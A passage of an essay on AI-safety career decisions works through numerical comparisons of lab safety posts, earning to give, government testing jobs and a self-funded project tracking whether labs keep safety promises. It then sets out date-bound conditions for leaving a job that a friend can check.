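The unit in the next three cases is a year's work by an average safety researcher. One unit costs about $380,000 at the Anthropic fellowship's rates for pay and computing. All the other inputs are guesses that readers should replace with their own.

A graduate can either join a quant firm at $600,000 a year and donate $200,000 of it annually, or join a lab's safety team and donate nothing. At today's value, her donations would buy 0.53 units a year. Under the middle guess about the money promised by Anthropic's staff and founders, they would do as much good as $69,000 a year does now, or 0.18 units a year.

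At the lab she would produce 0.6 units in a typical early year, because she is still learning, and half of that would have happened without her. Subtracting about a twentieth of the remainder for bringing AGI closer leaves 0.29 units, so she should choose the lab.

The answer depends on how far the value of donations falls. The quant job would be better if her gift kept more than about 54 per cent of its present value. If the low guess about the promised money is right, her gift keeps two-thirds of its value and buys 0.35 units. She might also expect her gift to keep its value if she wants to fund groups that lab employees avoid. In either case she should take the quant job, provided she will actually give the money away.

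### An engineer choosing between a lab and government

An engineer with ten years' experience has offers of $540,000 from a lab's safety team and $180,000 from a government testing body. She would donate $100,000 a year from the lab salary and nothing from the government one. The lab has several strong candidates, while the government body has struggled to find anyone with her experience. But the government body has fewer chips and less access to the models, so she would get less done there.

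| Units a year | Lab safety post | Government post |
|---|---|---|
| What she produces | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Share that would have happened anyway | 70% | 30% |
| What she adds through her work | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Harm from bringing AGI closer | −0.02 | 0 |
| Value of her donations | +0.09 | 0 |
| Total | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The government job comes out ahead even though it pays a third as much and she would produce less in it, but this assumes that somebody uses her findings. If officials or labs ignored enough of them to reduce the change she brings about by more than about a quarter, its total would fall below 0.52 and she should take the lab job. Her decision should depend less on the salary than on a few conversations with people who already work there. She can ask them which faults a lab fixed because of their tests and what happened to the findings that a lab disputed.

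She also has to be able to live on $180,000. If her mortgage and school fees already exceed that salary after tax, the government post isn't a real alternative until she cuts her spending.

### Someone with a project and no offer

A software engineer has neither offer but wants to build a public record of whether AI labs keep their safety promises. He has $40,000 in savings and can live on $3,000 a month, so nine months of full-time work would leave him with $13,000. He thinks the project has a 10 per cent chance of attracting lasting funding. If it does, it will produce two units a year for three years. If it doesn't, he assumes it will achieve nothing and do no harm.

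The project is worth 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6 units. His best alternative is to keep his job and apply for safety posts in the evenings. He has perhaps a 30 per cent chance of getting one, and would then add 0.3 units a year for three years, so applying is worth 0.27 units. On these figures he should start the project.

The result reverses if the chance of success is below 4.5 per cent, and he can't honestly tell 10 per cent from 4. A cheap test would help. For three months he keeps his job, builds a small version covering one lab, and sends it to 20 journalists and legislative staff. He counts the test as passed if three of them use it in their work. Suppose a project that would eventually succeed has an 80 per cent chance of passing, and one that would fail has a 20 per cent chance. A pass raises his estimate from 10 per cent to

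(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31 per cent

while a failed test lowers it to about 2.7 per cent. He should resign if the project passes and keep applying for jobs if it doesn't. He has only a 26 per cent chance of passing, so he will probably end up applying, but he will have lost some evenings and not most of his savings. The test would also give him something to show a funder, who might then pay for the nine months.

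### Leaving conditions a friend can check

People tend to drift from their good intentions gradually, so a useful condition for quitting is tied to a date or a public event and based on evidence that a friend can see without learning company secrets.

| Person | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate at the lab | "I'll leave if the company becomes reckless." | The lab withdraws its published promise to test models for dangerous abilities before release. |
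| Graduate at the lab | "I won't drift into product work." | In any three-month period, she marks fewer than half her working days in her diary as safety work. |
| Graduate at the quant firm | "I'll keep giving." | On 31 January, her receipts for the previous year total less than $200,000. |
| Engineer in government | "I'll go if nobody listens." | By 31 December 2028, she can't count three faults that a lab fixed because of her team's tests. |
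| Founder | "I'll give it a fair go." | By 31 December 2027, nobody has offered funding, or his savings fall below $13,000 before then. |

The engineer may have to keep the faults secret, but she can tell her friend the number. If she doesn't trust herself to count fairly, a colleague can do it.

A condition for leaving is easier to judge against events that have already happened. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2025 and promised to leave if the company dropped its pledge to pause would have had to leave in February 2026. If she thinks that would have been a mistake, her condition was too strict, and she should rewrite it before she needs it. If she thinks leaving would have been right but doubts that she would have done it, she needs more savings or a friend who will press her harder to keep her promise.

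Even a good condition will sometimes give a false alarm, so it is sensible to treat it as a strong default. A lab might withdraw a promise because it has adopted a stricter one, and a quant might miss her donation target because she was ill. If the condition is met, she has 30 days to explain to her friend in writing why she should stay. If the friend isn't convinced, she starts applying for other jobs and hands in her notice within six months. She can change the conditions at any time, but changes take effect only after three months, so she can't drop a condition in the week it is met.
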